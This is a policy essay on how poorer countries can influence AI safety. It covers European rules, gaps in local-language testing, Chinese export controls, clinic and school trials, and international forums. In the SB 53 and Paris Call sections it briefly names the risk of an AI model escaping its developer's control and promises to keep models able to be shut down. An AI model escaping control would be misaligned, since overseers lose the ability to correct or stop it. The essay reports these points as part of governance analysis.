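Siegmann and Anderljung give several estimates of Europe's share of the world AI market. Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2021, or 20%. The European Commission's estimate, based on software sales, was 22%, and an estimate based on the EU's share of the world economy was 15%. These figures are old and rough, but no single low-income country has a share close to any of them.

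The AI Act's reach is much narrower than Europe's market share suggests. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems in the EU to count as high-risk. Many of those are for border control, policing or deciding who gets public benefits. European governments often buy such systems from European suppliers, so there may be no global product to change. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the rules were more likely to spread through medical devices and other products that companies sell worldwide. They also doubted that bans would spread, because a company can withdraw a banned feature in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

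They were less certain about general models such as those behind chatbots. In 2022, EU governments were considering a version of the Act that put the responsibility on companies that used a general model for something risky, rather than on its developer. The Act as passed in 2024 puts some duties on developers and requires those with the most capable models to test for serious risks. A fix for such a risk is likely to reach Nigeria if it changes the model itself, but the EU has no particular reason to ask for tests in Hausa.

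Bradford thinks regulatory capacity depends on income per person, which is one reason she expected an equivalent "Beijing effect" to take a long time. Vietnam's AI law suggests that a middle-income country can write strict rules. But Vietnam would also have to enforce them, because a company won't change its product worldwide to comply with a rule it can ignore even in Vietnam.

ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticizes the Brussels effect on the grounds that Europe imposes its rules through access to its market, without democratic participation by the people affected or regard for local conditions. Bradford is more positive, arguing that countries with few specialists can in effect outsource regulation to a better-resourced agency. ITIF is right that people in Kano had no vote on the AI Act, but for a Hausa speaker with a sick child, the bigger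 problem is probably that European rules require too little of Google in Hausa.

### One model, uneven protection

Siegmann and Anderljung give an inequality for a company's second decision, whether to sell one version or several. Leaving out some smaller costs, a company extends a European safeguard to the rest of the world when

lost revenue + extra running costs < cost of keeping separate versions

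The lost revenue comes from customers outside Europe who would have preferred the product without the safeguard. The cost of separate versions depends on how early in a model's development they have to diverge. The two researchers call this divergence forking.

| | Retraining the whole model | Adding a warning to each answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost revenue and running costs outside Europe | $10 million | $5 million |
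| Cost of keeping separate versions | $40 million | $1 million |
| Result | One version everywhere | Warning in Europe only |

A developer that had to change its training data for Europe would probably use the retrained model everywhere, because keeping the old behaviour elsewhere would require a second expensive model. But it can switch a warning on or off by country in an afternoon, so it could add a warning in Europe without adding it elsewhere.

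Even where conditions favor extending a law's protections abroad, companies often treat customers differently depending on where they live. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another company. That is a high share for a foreign law, but the other 42% didn't offer Americans both rights.

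Language makes the problem worse, because a developer can protect people unequally without maintaining separate versions. Google can run the same model with the same written policy in Berlin and Kano, and the model may still handle German far better than Hausa. Testing, examples of good answers and human graders cost extra for each language, so a developer can pay for them in German and skip them in Hausa. Bradford's theory mostly concerns differences between countries, so it doesn't account for this difference between languages.

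Facebook also had rules on hate speech that it could not enforce everywhere. In 2016 Facebook, Google and other companies agreed to a European code of conduct, which they then applied worldwide, as Siegmann and Anderljung note. By the time of the army's attacks in 2017, people in Myanmar had much the same protection on paper as Europeans, but Facebook had too few reviewers who could read Burmese to apply its rules there.

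Among Africans, the better-educated people who use European languages would therefore get most of the protection from European rules. A test in Portuguese would help Mozambicans who ask their questions in Portuguese, but would do little for those who ask in Makhuwa, the country's most widely spoken local language.

This also works in poorer countries' favour. If Nigeria persuaded Google to improve Gemini's medical answers in Hausa, Google would have little reason to withhold the improvement from Hausa speakers in Niger, because keeping a worse version for them would only add work. Nigeria could plausibly set a standard for AI in Hausa, even though it can't set a global one. India could do the same for Bengali, and people in Bangladesh would benefit.

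### Does an easy market weaken strict rules elsewhere?

Early adoption in lightly regulated countries could also weaken rules in stricter ones. If developers can find plenty of users in Nigeria and Indonesia, they might stay out of Europe until it relaxes its rules. Other governments might then loosen their own rules to compete, causing a race to the bottom.

Strict environmental standards, by contrast, have often spread from one country to another. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Perkins and Neumayer, who found that countries with more multinational companies and more imports were more likely to have strict emission standards for cars. A carmaker that already builds cleaner engines for one large market has less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere, and may even want it, because it puts competitors with dirtier engines at a disadvantage. The finding is a correlation, so something else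 about open economies could explain part of it. Birdsall and Wheeler also described American pollution standards spreading to South America.

Rules also seem to spread further in global industries. European rules on chemicals spread widely because large chemical companies sell all over the world, but European rules on metals did not, because most metal producers sell within one region. Like the large chemical companies, AI developers sell worldwide.

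Pollution has sometimes moved to where rules are weaker. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, American companies sent more used car batteries to Mexico, where recycling plants faced looser limits. The lead rule covered how factories operated, not the lead they sold, so a company can move the polluting work abroad and still sell the same metal to American customers. Car emissions rules apply to the car itself, so building it abroad doesn't avoid them.

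Rules on most chatbot safeguards, like emission standards for cars, apply where the product is sold. A developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules for the answers those customers get, however many users it has in Nigeria. Rules about how a developer works, such as how it guards its unreleased models or treats the people who label its data, are easier to escape by moving, so a race to the bottom is more plausible with these rules.

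The order in which companies launch chatbots also gives some evidence. Google opened Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. Bard launched there in July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked questions and Google gave users more information and control. Meta brought its assistant to Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Zambia in April 2024 but to the EU only in March 2025, with fewer features.

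Both companies launched first in countries where they expected less regulatory trouble, so early adopters there got the product before European regulators had finished reviewing it. But neither company stayed out of Europe. The easier markets gave them somewhere to operate while they waited, but did not replace European revenue. The EU has since postponed many of its AI rules, but the politicians who wanted the delay talked mainly about competing with the United States and China, not about the risk that companies would offer chatbots in Africa instead of Europe.

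OpenAI's dispute with Italy shows that safeguards a developer adds under pressure from one country may not reach users elsewhere. Italy's data protection regulator stopped ChatGPT from operating there in March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice for everyone, which was inexpensive, but it offered the new form for objecting to the use of personal data in training only to Europeans and applied the age check only in Italy.

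There is therefore little evidence that adoption in poorer countries weakens rules in richer ones. Adoption may do more to discourage rules in the poorer countries themselves. The Kenyan senators who rejected an AI bill were worried about losing local developers, and a government that sees its neighbour use light rules to attract a data centre may have the same worry.

### Bargaining power and dependence

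User growth does affect what developers build. Singh said that most Indians don't use English as their main language, so OpenAI was focusing on Hindi and regional languages, as well as voice features and cheap Android phones. No regulator had to demand this, because OpenAI needs those languages to reach its next users.

However, a model that writes better Hindi does not necessarily give safer answers in Hindi. Users notice clumsy grammar sooner than a wrong dose, so the market gives developers a reason to fix the grammar. Governments may have to use their leverage to get dangerous errors fixed.

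Premise 4, that these markets have little safety leverage, is true of a small, poor country that makes a demand on its own that is hard for the developer to meet. It is much less true of India, and it may not hold for smaller countries that jointly make a demand that is easy to meet, or that have evidence that would embarrass the developer. The three Asian governments that blocked Grok had different laws but made much the same complaint, and xAI could address it with one set of changes.

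Adoption can also make a country dependent on AI, but often not on any one developer. A student in Lagos who uses ChatGPT every day can switch to Gemini in minutes. If Nigeria blocked ChatGPT, she would lose her old conversations and some convenience, so the government could credibly threaten to block it, though not every chatbot at once. Competition therefore protects a government's leverage over each developer, as long as at least one rival meets the government's demands.

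Institutions find it harder to switch suppliers. A bank that has built its loan checks around one company's model has to retest them on another, and a school system may have to retrain its teachers. Early adoption by institutions therefore probably does weaken the government's leverage over the developer. A ministry can limit this loss by keeping its own copies of prompts, test questions and records in a format that another supplier can use.

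The two effects can occur in the same country. India has a lot of leverage over a consumer chatbot with five free competitors, but much less over a model its software companies have built into thousands of products.

### Open weights and China's draft export controls

The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off a government that has downloaded it, but it also can't fix the downloaded copy. Pressure on Meta therefore wouldn't improve the safeguards of a Llama model already on a clinic's computer.

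The clinic, however, is subject to local law. Although NAFDAC can't retrain Llama, it could tell a Nigerian company to add a filter to a medical service or take the service offline. Open weights therefore let a regulator use ordinary domestic regulation instead of having to persuade a foreign developer, but this helps only if someone local has the skills to repair the model. Open weights also make deliberate misuse harder to stop.

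Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including DeepSeek's, so their future supply depends partly on the Chinese government. In July 2026 the consultancy Trivium China said Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad, just as Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list (商务部 (2026)). The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad.

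According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Models trained on what Chinese law classes as important data would also need one. The commerce ministry explained how the rules would apply abroad in an interview that 央视新闻 published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The table shows what the rules would mean for, say, a Kenyan hospital group that wanted to use a Chinese model.

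| How the hospital gets the model | Under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| As a small version that runs on its own devices | Not covered |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered |
| By downloading weights that a company publishes in future | Company can get an automatic licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud outside China | Company can get an automatic licence |
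| As an unpublished restricted model on the hospital's servers | Company needs an ordinary licence |
| As a model trained on China's most sensitive "core data" | Banned |

Some well-known models are above the limits. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, 荣 reports. The public versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, but Baidu has kept ERNIE's weights private and would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's computers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters. It ranks among the world's top ten, but its weights are already public too.

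The draft is milder than some people had feared. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, but the draft doesn't restrict apps or programming interfaces. According to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. That account has links to Chinese state media and was arguing that the rules wouldn't cut off foreign access, so it had reason to pick encouraging cases.

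Under the draft, poorer countries would be most exposed to Beijing's approval when running a new private model themselves, which is the most independent way to use one. A hospital would have to wait for a licence to do this, but it could freely send its patients' questions to a company's servers, where the company controls every safeguard. China also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives governments a reason to join and Beijing a benefit it could withhold.

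The policy of automatically licensing open releases could change. Beijing could make later approvals slower, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. A government that wanted a secure fallback could save a copy of a good public model now, though running one of the largest would still be expensive. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, more than 60 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has.

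## Should rules come before adoption?

A government with little influence over foreign developers can still decide when its own clinics, schools and ministries start using AI, and what to ask of developers before they do. Some people want it to adopt AI now and regulate when problems appear. Others want infrastructure and rules in place before wide use. The World Bank wants countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them as they go.

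### Adopt first, sequence, or adapt along the way

The argument for adopting AI before making rules is that waiting also does harm. *Africa's AI Crossroads* (Raikundalia, 2026) bases this argument on the history of Kenya's undersea internet cable. A group of 23 countries had spent three years discussing a shared cable when Kenya left the talks and made its own deal with a company from the United Arab Emirates. The cable landed in June 2009, and the monthly price of bandwidth fell from $3,500 per megabyte to about $400. Bitange Ndemo, one of the officials behind the deal, now tells African governments, "Do not kill the baby before it's born," as a warning against over-regulating AI.

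The cable shows that delay can be costly, but negotiations over infrastructure caused that delay, not safety rules. Raikundalia also lists M-Pesa among the things that followed the cable, although M-Pesa launched two years before it. People who want to adopt first often argue that early rules would have stopped mobile money. Requiring a banking licence might have, but M-Pesa grew under the conditions that the central bank set at its launch.

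Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* argues that joining the AI revolution too early is more dangerous than missing it. The essay describes a small hospital in Gabon where nurses keep records in paper ledgers and sometimes misplace a patient's whole history. Only 38% of Africans are online. Nearly 12 million enter the job market each year, while their economies create about 3 million formal jobs, so AI that replaced call-centre staff in Kenya or back-office workers in Nigeria could do a lot of damage before other work appeared. The essay recommends that governments establish control over data, build digital identity and payment systems, and test AI in sandboxes and pilots before using it widely.

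The point about foundations is stronger than the one about jobs. An AI tool that checks a clinician's electronic notes is no use to a hospital with a paper ledger. On jobs, the World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, though call centres may be more exposed than average. A government also can't decide when people start using free chatbots, so sequencing is mainly advice for institutions. The woman in Kano can ask AI Mode about her child's fever whether or not the local hospital has digitised its records.

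The World Bank proposes that countries first adopt available tools, then adapt them to local conditions and, over time, advance towards building frontier AI. It would have governments initially rely on voluntary industry standards and apply existing laws where the standards fall short. Existing laws could work for a biased loan decision, but they may not cover bad medical advice from a general chatbot.

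The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, seems closer to Raikundalia's view. He calls AI a lifeline that developing economies should seize, and says they must hurry. The first benefit he mentions is better medical care, but in the full report the Bank describes language models in frontline health care as "not yet a priority".

Supporters of all these positions would allow pilots and accept some regulation, so they are closer than their slogans suggest. Their disagreement is about how much people lose while a government prepares and how easily it can correct mistakes later.

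### What patients would lose by waiting

Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows an alert if something looks wrong. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest, a sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult.

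One case can't show how often the tool helps. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

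The raw percentages are slightly misleading because the two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of the patients in the analysis, and officers without it saw 24. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore suggests that any benefit is probably small.

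The tool did improve the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. Of 1,000 serious alerts, the experts judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

An earlier study at the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), was more encouraging. It covered almost 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. But doctors counted the errors from written records, and better notes can make the same care look better.

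A study in Kano suggests that this is a real problem. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two private clinics drafted a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor separately examined and treated each patient, then rated both plans blind. Because of an early labelling error, the researchers could use these ratings for only 491 visits.

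The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. The model's advice was based only on what the health worker had written down, so it couldn't take into account a symptom the worker had overlooked.

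The model made almost four suggestions per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. A rule that a health worker must approve AI advice would therefore have filtered out few of the bad suggestions.

Neither study settles what AI could do for patients. Penda already audits its care, so clinics with lower standards might gain more, and developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients. Both studies tested tools for health workers, so they reveal little about chatbots that advise parents directly.

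Trials like these are rare. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The figure comes from a March 2026 search that found 9,762 studies of AI health tools. Of these, 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and 17 of those measured causal effects.

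The 0.2% figure can mislead because it excludes trials in well-equipped hospitals in rich countries, and because many of the other studies were not designed to test a tool on patients. The count of 17 is more informative, and it is a very small number for health ministries to rely on when they choose among hundreds of products.

### What pupils would lose by waiting

The results in schools are better. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs, supervised by teachers, to practise English with Microsoft's Copilot in up to twelve 90-minute sessions. A lottery decided who could attend.

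The pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was 0.24, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The pupils who won a place also did better on their schools' own English exam.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the chatbot, because the other pupils got no extra lessons. Eighteen hours of supervised English practice might have helped without AI. Many pupils also missed the final test, with 64% of the lottery's winners taking it but only 50% of the losers. The researchers still found a gain after checking for this, but it fell by half, to 0.16, when they left out the largest school. They also projected gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, but a ministry shouldn't base its budget on that projection, because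 it assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate.

A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids some of these problems. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes could use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons. Their pupils gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the rest. Since the chatbot was part of ordinary lessons, extra teaching time is a less likely explanation than in Benin City. Far fewer pupils dropped out too, and 1,637 remained at the end, according to the AEA RCT Registry. But Google was testing its own product, and 48 classes are few enough for a handful of unusually good teachers to affect the result.

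The average effect is probably smaller. The World Bank reports an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations across 17 estimates from six earlier studies. In one of those studies, Turkish pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than pupils who had never used one. A version designed to protect learning reduced this harm. A ministry could ask for such a version from the first day without delaying adoption.

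Waiting also has a benefit, because the evidence is improving quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 causal studies of AI in education, up from 20 in its previous review in March. A ministry that postponed a national contract by a year could have much better evidence for choosing a product, but its pupils would go without an AI tutor in the meantime.

### When a late correction is cheap

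A short delay for testing can prevent more harm than it causes if a fault would otherwise last long enough. Suppose a country's clinics handle a million visits a year, and an AI tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 visits, which is the best estimate from Kenya. Testing the tool for two months before launch would allow about 830 failures that it could have prevented.

Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the tool has a fault, such as bad advice about one medicine, that causes one extra failure per 1,000 visits, and that the test would find it. Testing first is better if

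chance of a fault × failures it causes per year × years until someone fixes it > failures during the delay

If someone would have fixed the fault within a month anyway, testing first prevents about 17 failures on average, so launching at once is better. If the fault would have lasted five years, testing first prevents about 1,000, so the delay is worthwhile. If the tool doesn't help patients, which the Kenyan trial can't rule out, they lose nothing by waiting.

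The Kenyan trial had a fault that was easy to fix. A wrong setting in the records system gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. The team soon noticed and corrected it, after 45 violations of the trial's rules. A developer can change a hosted chatbot's instructions just as easily, but someone has to notice the problem first, and an ordinary clinic has no research team checking its records.

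A downloaded model is harder to fix because a health ministry would have to find every clinic that runs it and get each one to install the corrected version.

A ministry can struggle to get a national records system changed even if the supplier could repair it in an afternoon. The World Bank describes how a ministry can become tied to a supplier before it signs a contract. A company offers a cheap pilot, or a donor pays for one. Officials then connect the system to others, adjust its settings and accumulate corrections, and a competitor would have to start without any of this. If the system later confuses two medicines in Hausa, the ministry can ask for a repair but can't easily threaten to switch suppliers.

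Some harm remains even after a government stops using a system. According to the World Bank, software that Dutch tax officials used to look for welfare fraud between 2015 and 2019 wrongly identified over 26,000 people as suspects, a disproportionate number of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs, went bankrupt or divorced, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021. The Netherlands has strong courts and a parliament that investigated, but in a country with weaker institutions, such mistakes could take even longer to discover.

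Lost skills may also be hard to recover. Agweyu and colleagues warn that health workers who rely on AI could lose some of their own ability. If they do, a clinic that stopped using AI might provide worse care than it did before adopting it. Popularity also makes rules harder to enforce, as India found when it postponed its cap on the two largest payment apps.

Adding rules later is therefore reasonable for a hosted tutor that teachers supervise, as long as someone tests its answers from the start. It is dangerous for software that decides who gets benefits, a records system that only one company can run, or a downloaded model in hundreds of clinics. A government needs its main safeguards in place before it starts using those systems.

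### Tools for governments that have already started

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier just before it signs a contract. The World Bank advises governments to keep the right to export their data and the system's accumulated history, to use different models, and to reopen high-stakes contracts to competition. These principles don't cover language, although more than three quarters of the poorer economies in the Bank's survey called weak support for local languages an important barrier. A contract could let the ministry withhold the final payment until, for example, Hausa-speaking nurses have graded the system's answers to a few hundred questions. It could also require a new test after each major update.

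Rwanda already has a procurement framework that could accommodate a local-language test. Agencies describe a public problem instead of specifying a product, and companies compete through a series of milestones. One milestone could be a test in Kinyarwanda, the national language. The framework is an example of buying in stages, but not of a contract that requires local-language tests.

Procurement gives the poorest countries less influence than their total spending suggests. Public purchases make up 15% to 22% of GDP in many developing countries, but few of these purchases involve AI. The World Bank found only 36 purchases of AI for frontline services by 15 low-income countries in its contract data, compared with 1,443 by 34 high-income countries. The data miss some purchases, but a single ministry in a low-income country is unlikely to be an important customer for a large developer.

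A staged licence lets a service start small and expand as it passes checks. M-Pesa had something close to one. Its transfers were limited at launch, and it asked the central bank before adding each new service. Penda introduced AI Consult in stages, though no regulator required it to. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer asked. A later version gave advice automatically, and Penda studied that version before the randomised trial.

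The Kano researchers were even more cautious. A doctor treated every patient, and nobody used the model's advice for treatment. A health regulator could require a study like this as the first stage of licensing a service like AwaDoc. The company could then offer the chatbot to a few thousand patients while a nurse checked the answers, and open it to everyone only if the results were good.

Donors could impose similar conditions where a ministry lacks the staff or bargaining power to do so. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the Kano study, but funding a test is different from refusing to fund a wider launch until a product passes one. Donors can also add to the problem by paying for a package that ties a ministry to its supplier, so a useful condition would cover who owns the records as well as whether the answers are safe.

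Countries can also share the work of testing. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and by 2025 several commercial products had passed its independent tests. A small country can use those results instead of repeating the tests. Governments in one region could also share the work of testing AI in their common languages, much as the Singapore-led group of AI institutes tested models in Swahili and nine other languages.

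Even a product that passes a shared test may be a poor purchase for a particular country. In Maharashtra, India, a government assessment found that tuberculosis software was cheaper and more accurate than the people who normally read the X-rays. In Nigerian health camps, adding the software to questions about symptoms found only eight more cases and significantly raised the cost of screening.

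## Where AI safety norms are set, and who takes part

The World Health Organization could set a common test for tuberculosis software because doctors largely agree on what it means to miss a case. No similar agreement exists on what makes a general chatbot safe. Developers, American state legislatures, standards committees, government AI institutes and diplomats are each deciding part of the answer. Poorer countries are best represented in the forums whose decisions are least binding on developers.

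### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the steps it will take if a model has one. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to write their own. One was Chinese and two were from the United Arab Emirates, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

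These frameworks concentrate on disasters. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. The previous version also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed it and said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its products. Someone who remembered how Myanmar's army used Facebook pages for propaganda might have argued for keeping persuasion on the list, but governments had no vote on the change.

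Developers also design most of the tests. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. The US government has largely accepted this arrangement. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that President Trump brought AI executives together in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relies mostly on companies regulating themselves.

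AI companies' own safety frameworks affect them more than any summit declaration does, because staff apply the frameworks before major releases and American states have begun to enforce them. A company can still rewrite its framework at any time.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each company writes its own framework, so California mostly enforces promises that developers chose to make.

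The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

If 20 million Hausa speakers each asked a chatbot ten health questions a year, and one answer in two million led to a death, 100 people would die each year, about twice the law's threshold. These deaths wouldn't count under the law because they would happen one at a time and bad medical advice isn't on its list. The law would cover an attack with an AI-designed virus that killed 51 people in Kano, since its definition doesn't depend on where the victims live.

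SB 53 also requires developers to state which languages a new model supports, but not to test its safety in them. If a developer lists Hausa, a Nigerian official could at least ask publicly how the model did on safety tests in Hausa.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the auditors mainly check a company against its own framework, they will notice that it has not tested its model in Hausa only if it had promised to.

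*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting at which participants said that California and New York had coordinated on what counts as an AI incident. That definition determines which failures a developer has to report. Foreign governments have no vote in American state legislatures, so poorer countries could influence the definition only indirectly. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria all nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review on which California's reporting rules draw, but their participation did not lead the law to cover everyday medical harm.

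### Technical standards

Standards can fill in details that a law or contract leaves vague, such as how to run a test and record the result. Two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly run the main international committee on AI. Each full member country, including India and China, has one vote. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, calls for an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and societies. Those effects would include wrong advice about malaria, which California's description doesn't cover. But the organisation decides how to assess them, so it could meet the standard without testing its model in Hausa.

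Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract refers to them. European standards will matter more because following them will help a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Europe's standards bodies approved the first of these European standards in the summer of 2026. Only European members could vote on it, so Nigeria, India and Brazil had no formal way to add a language requirement.

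The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is more open, and almost every country belongs to it. It held a workshop on AI testing in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe how a Chinese government research academy used the workshop to launch an initiative for pooling tests and expertise from around the world. Nigeria could propose a method at the ITU for testing AI answers to health questions in African languages. But it would need specialists who could spend months on committee work, and NAFDAC or a health ministry may have nobody to spare.

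### The network of government AI institutes

Some governments have set up institutes that test AI models. Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024, with Kenya as the only African member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network can't order a developer to do anything. Its members compare methods and run tests together, and some have separate arrangements with developers at home. The American institute has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Kenya's membership in the network doesn't by itself give it the same access.

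Kenya's seat probably helped get Swahili into the network's joint test of ten languages, which did not include Hausa. The test also included Telugu, although India was not a founding member, so a seat was not the only way to get a language included.

### Summits, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

The first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on the most advanced models. According to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*, 28 countries supported the summit's declaration, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. India hosted the series in February 2026, and 86 countries signed the resulting declaration, including the United States and China. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that this declaration contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI and that critics called it too generic to protect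 the public.

India got more from AI developers than from other governments. In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, companies promised to strengthen testing across languages and local settings. No one can fine them for leaving out a language such as Hausa, but the Frontier Model Forum has since linked its guidance on multilingual testing to the commitments.

Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya were guests at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, and so were executives from several AI companies. The guests joined the discussions, but the G7 leaders adopted the final declarations. The leaders' most specific promises on AI concerned children. One was to have chatbots adapt their language to a young user's age.

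In September the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted, but organised its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Canadian government listed ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) as signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch government's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and names nine companies. By 23 November President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

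The signatories promise to develop a common way of evaluating advanced models, publish results that aren't sensitive, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down the models they control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

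Sierra Leone, the only African country on the Dutch list, could benefit from the published test results, which the signatories want to make more accessible to countries in different regions. But the declaration focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It doesn't mention languages, so developers could meet its terms by publishing results only from English tests.

Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to his office. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and the African Union, which joined in 2023, are all G20 members, so they will have a say in the compact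 while it is still a proposal. A clause requiring independent checks in a model's main supported languages would be a modest addition now, but much harder to add once everyone had signed.

### The United Nations

The UN gives every country a seat but has no power over developers. In February 2026, its General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions (Danish, 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*). The panel has 40 members and two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its African members include Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate, who leads a laboratory for African languages in South Africa, according to the Canadian research funder IDRC.

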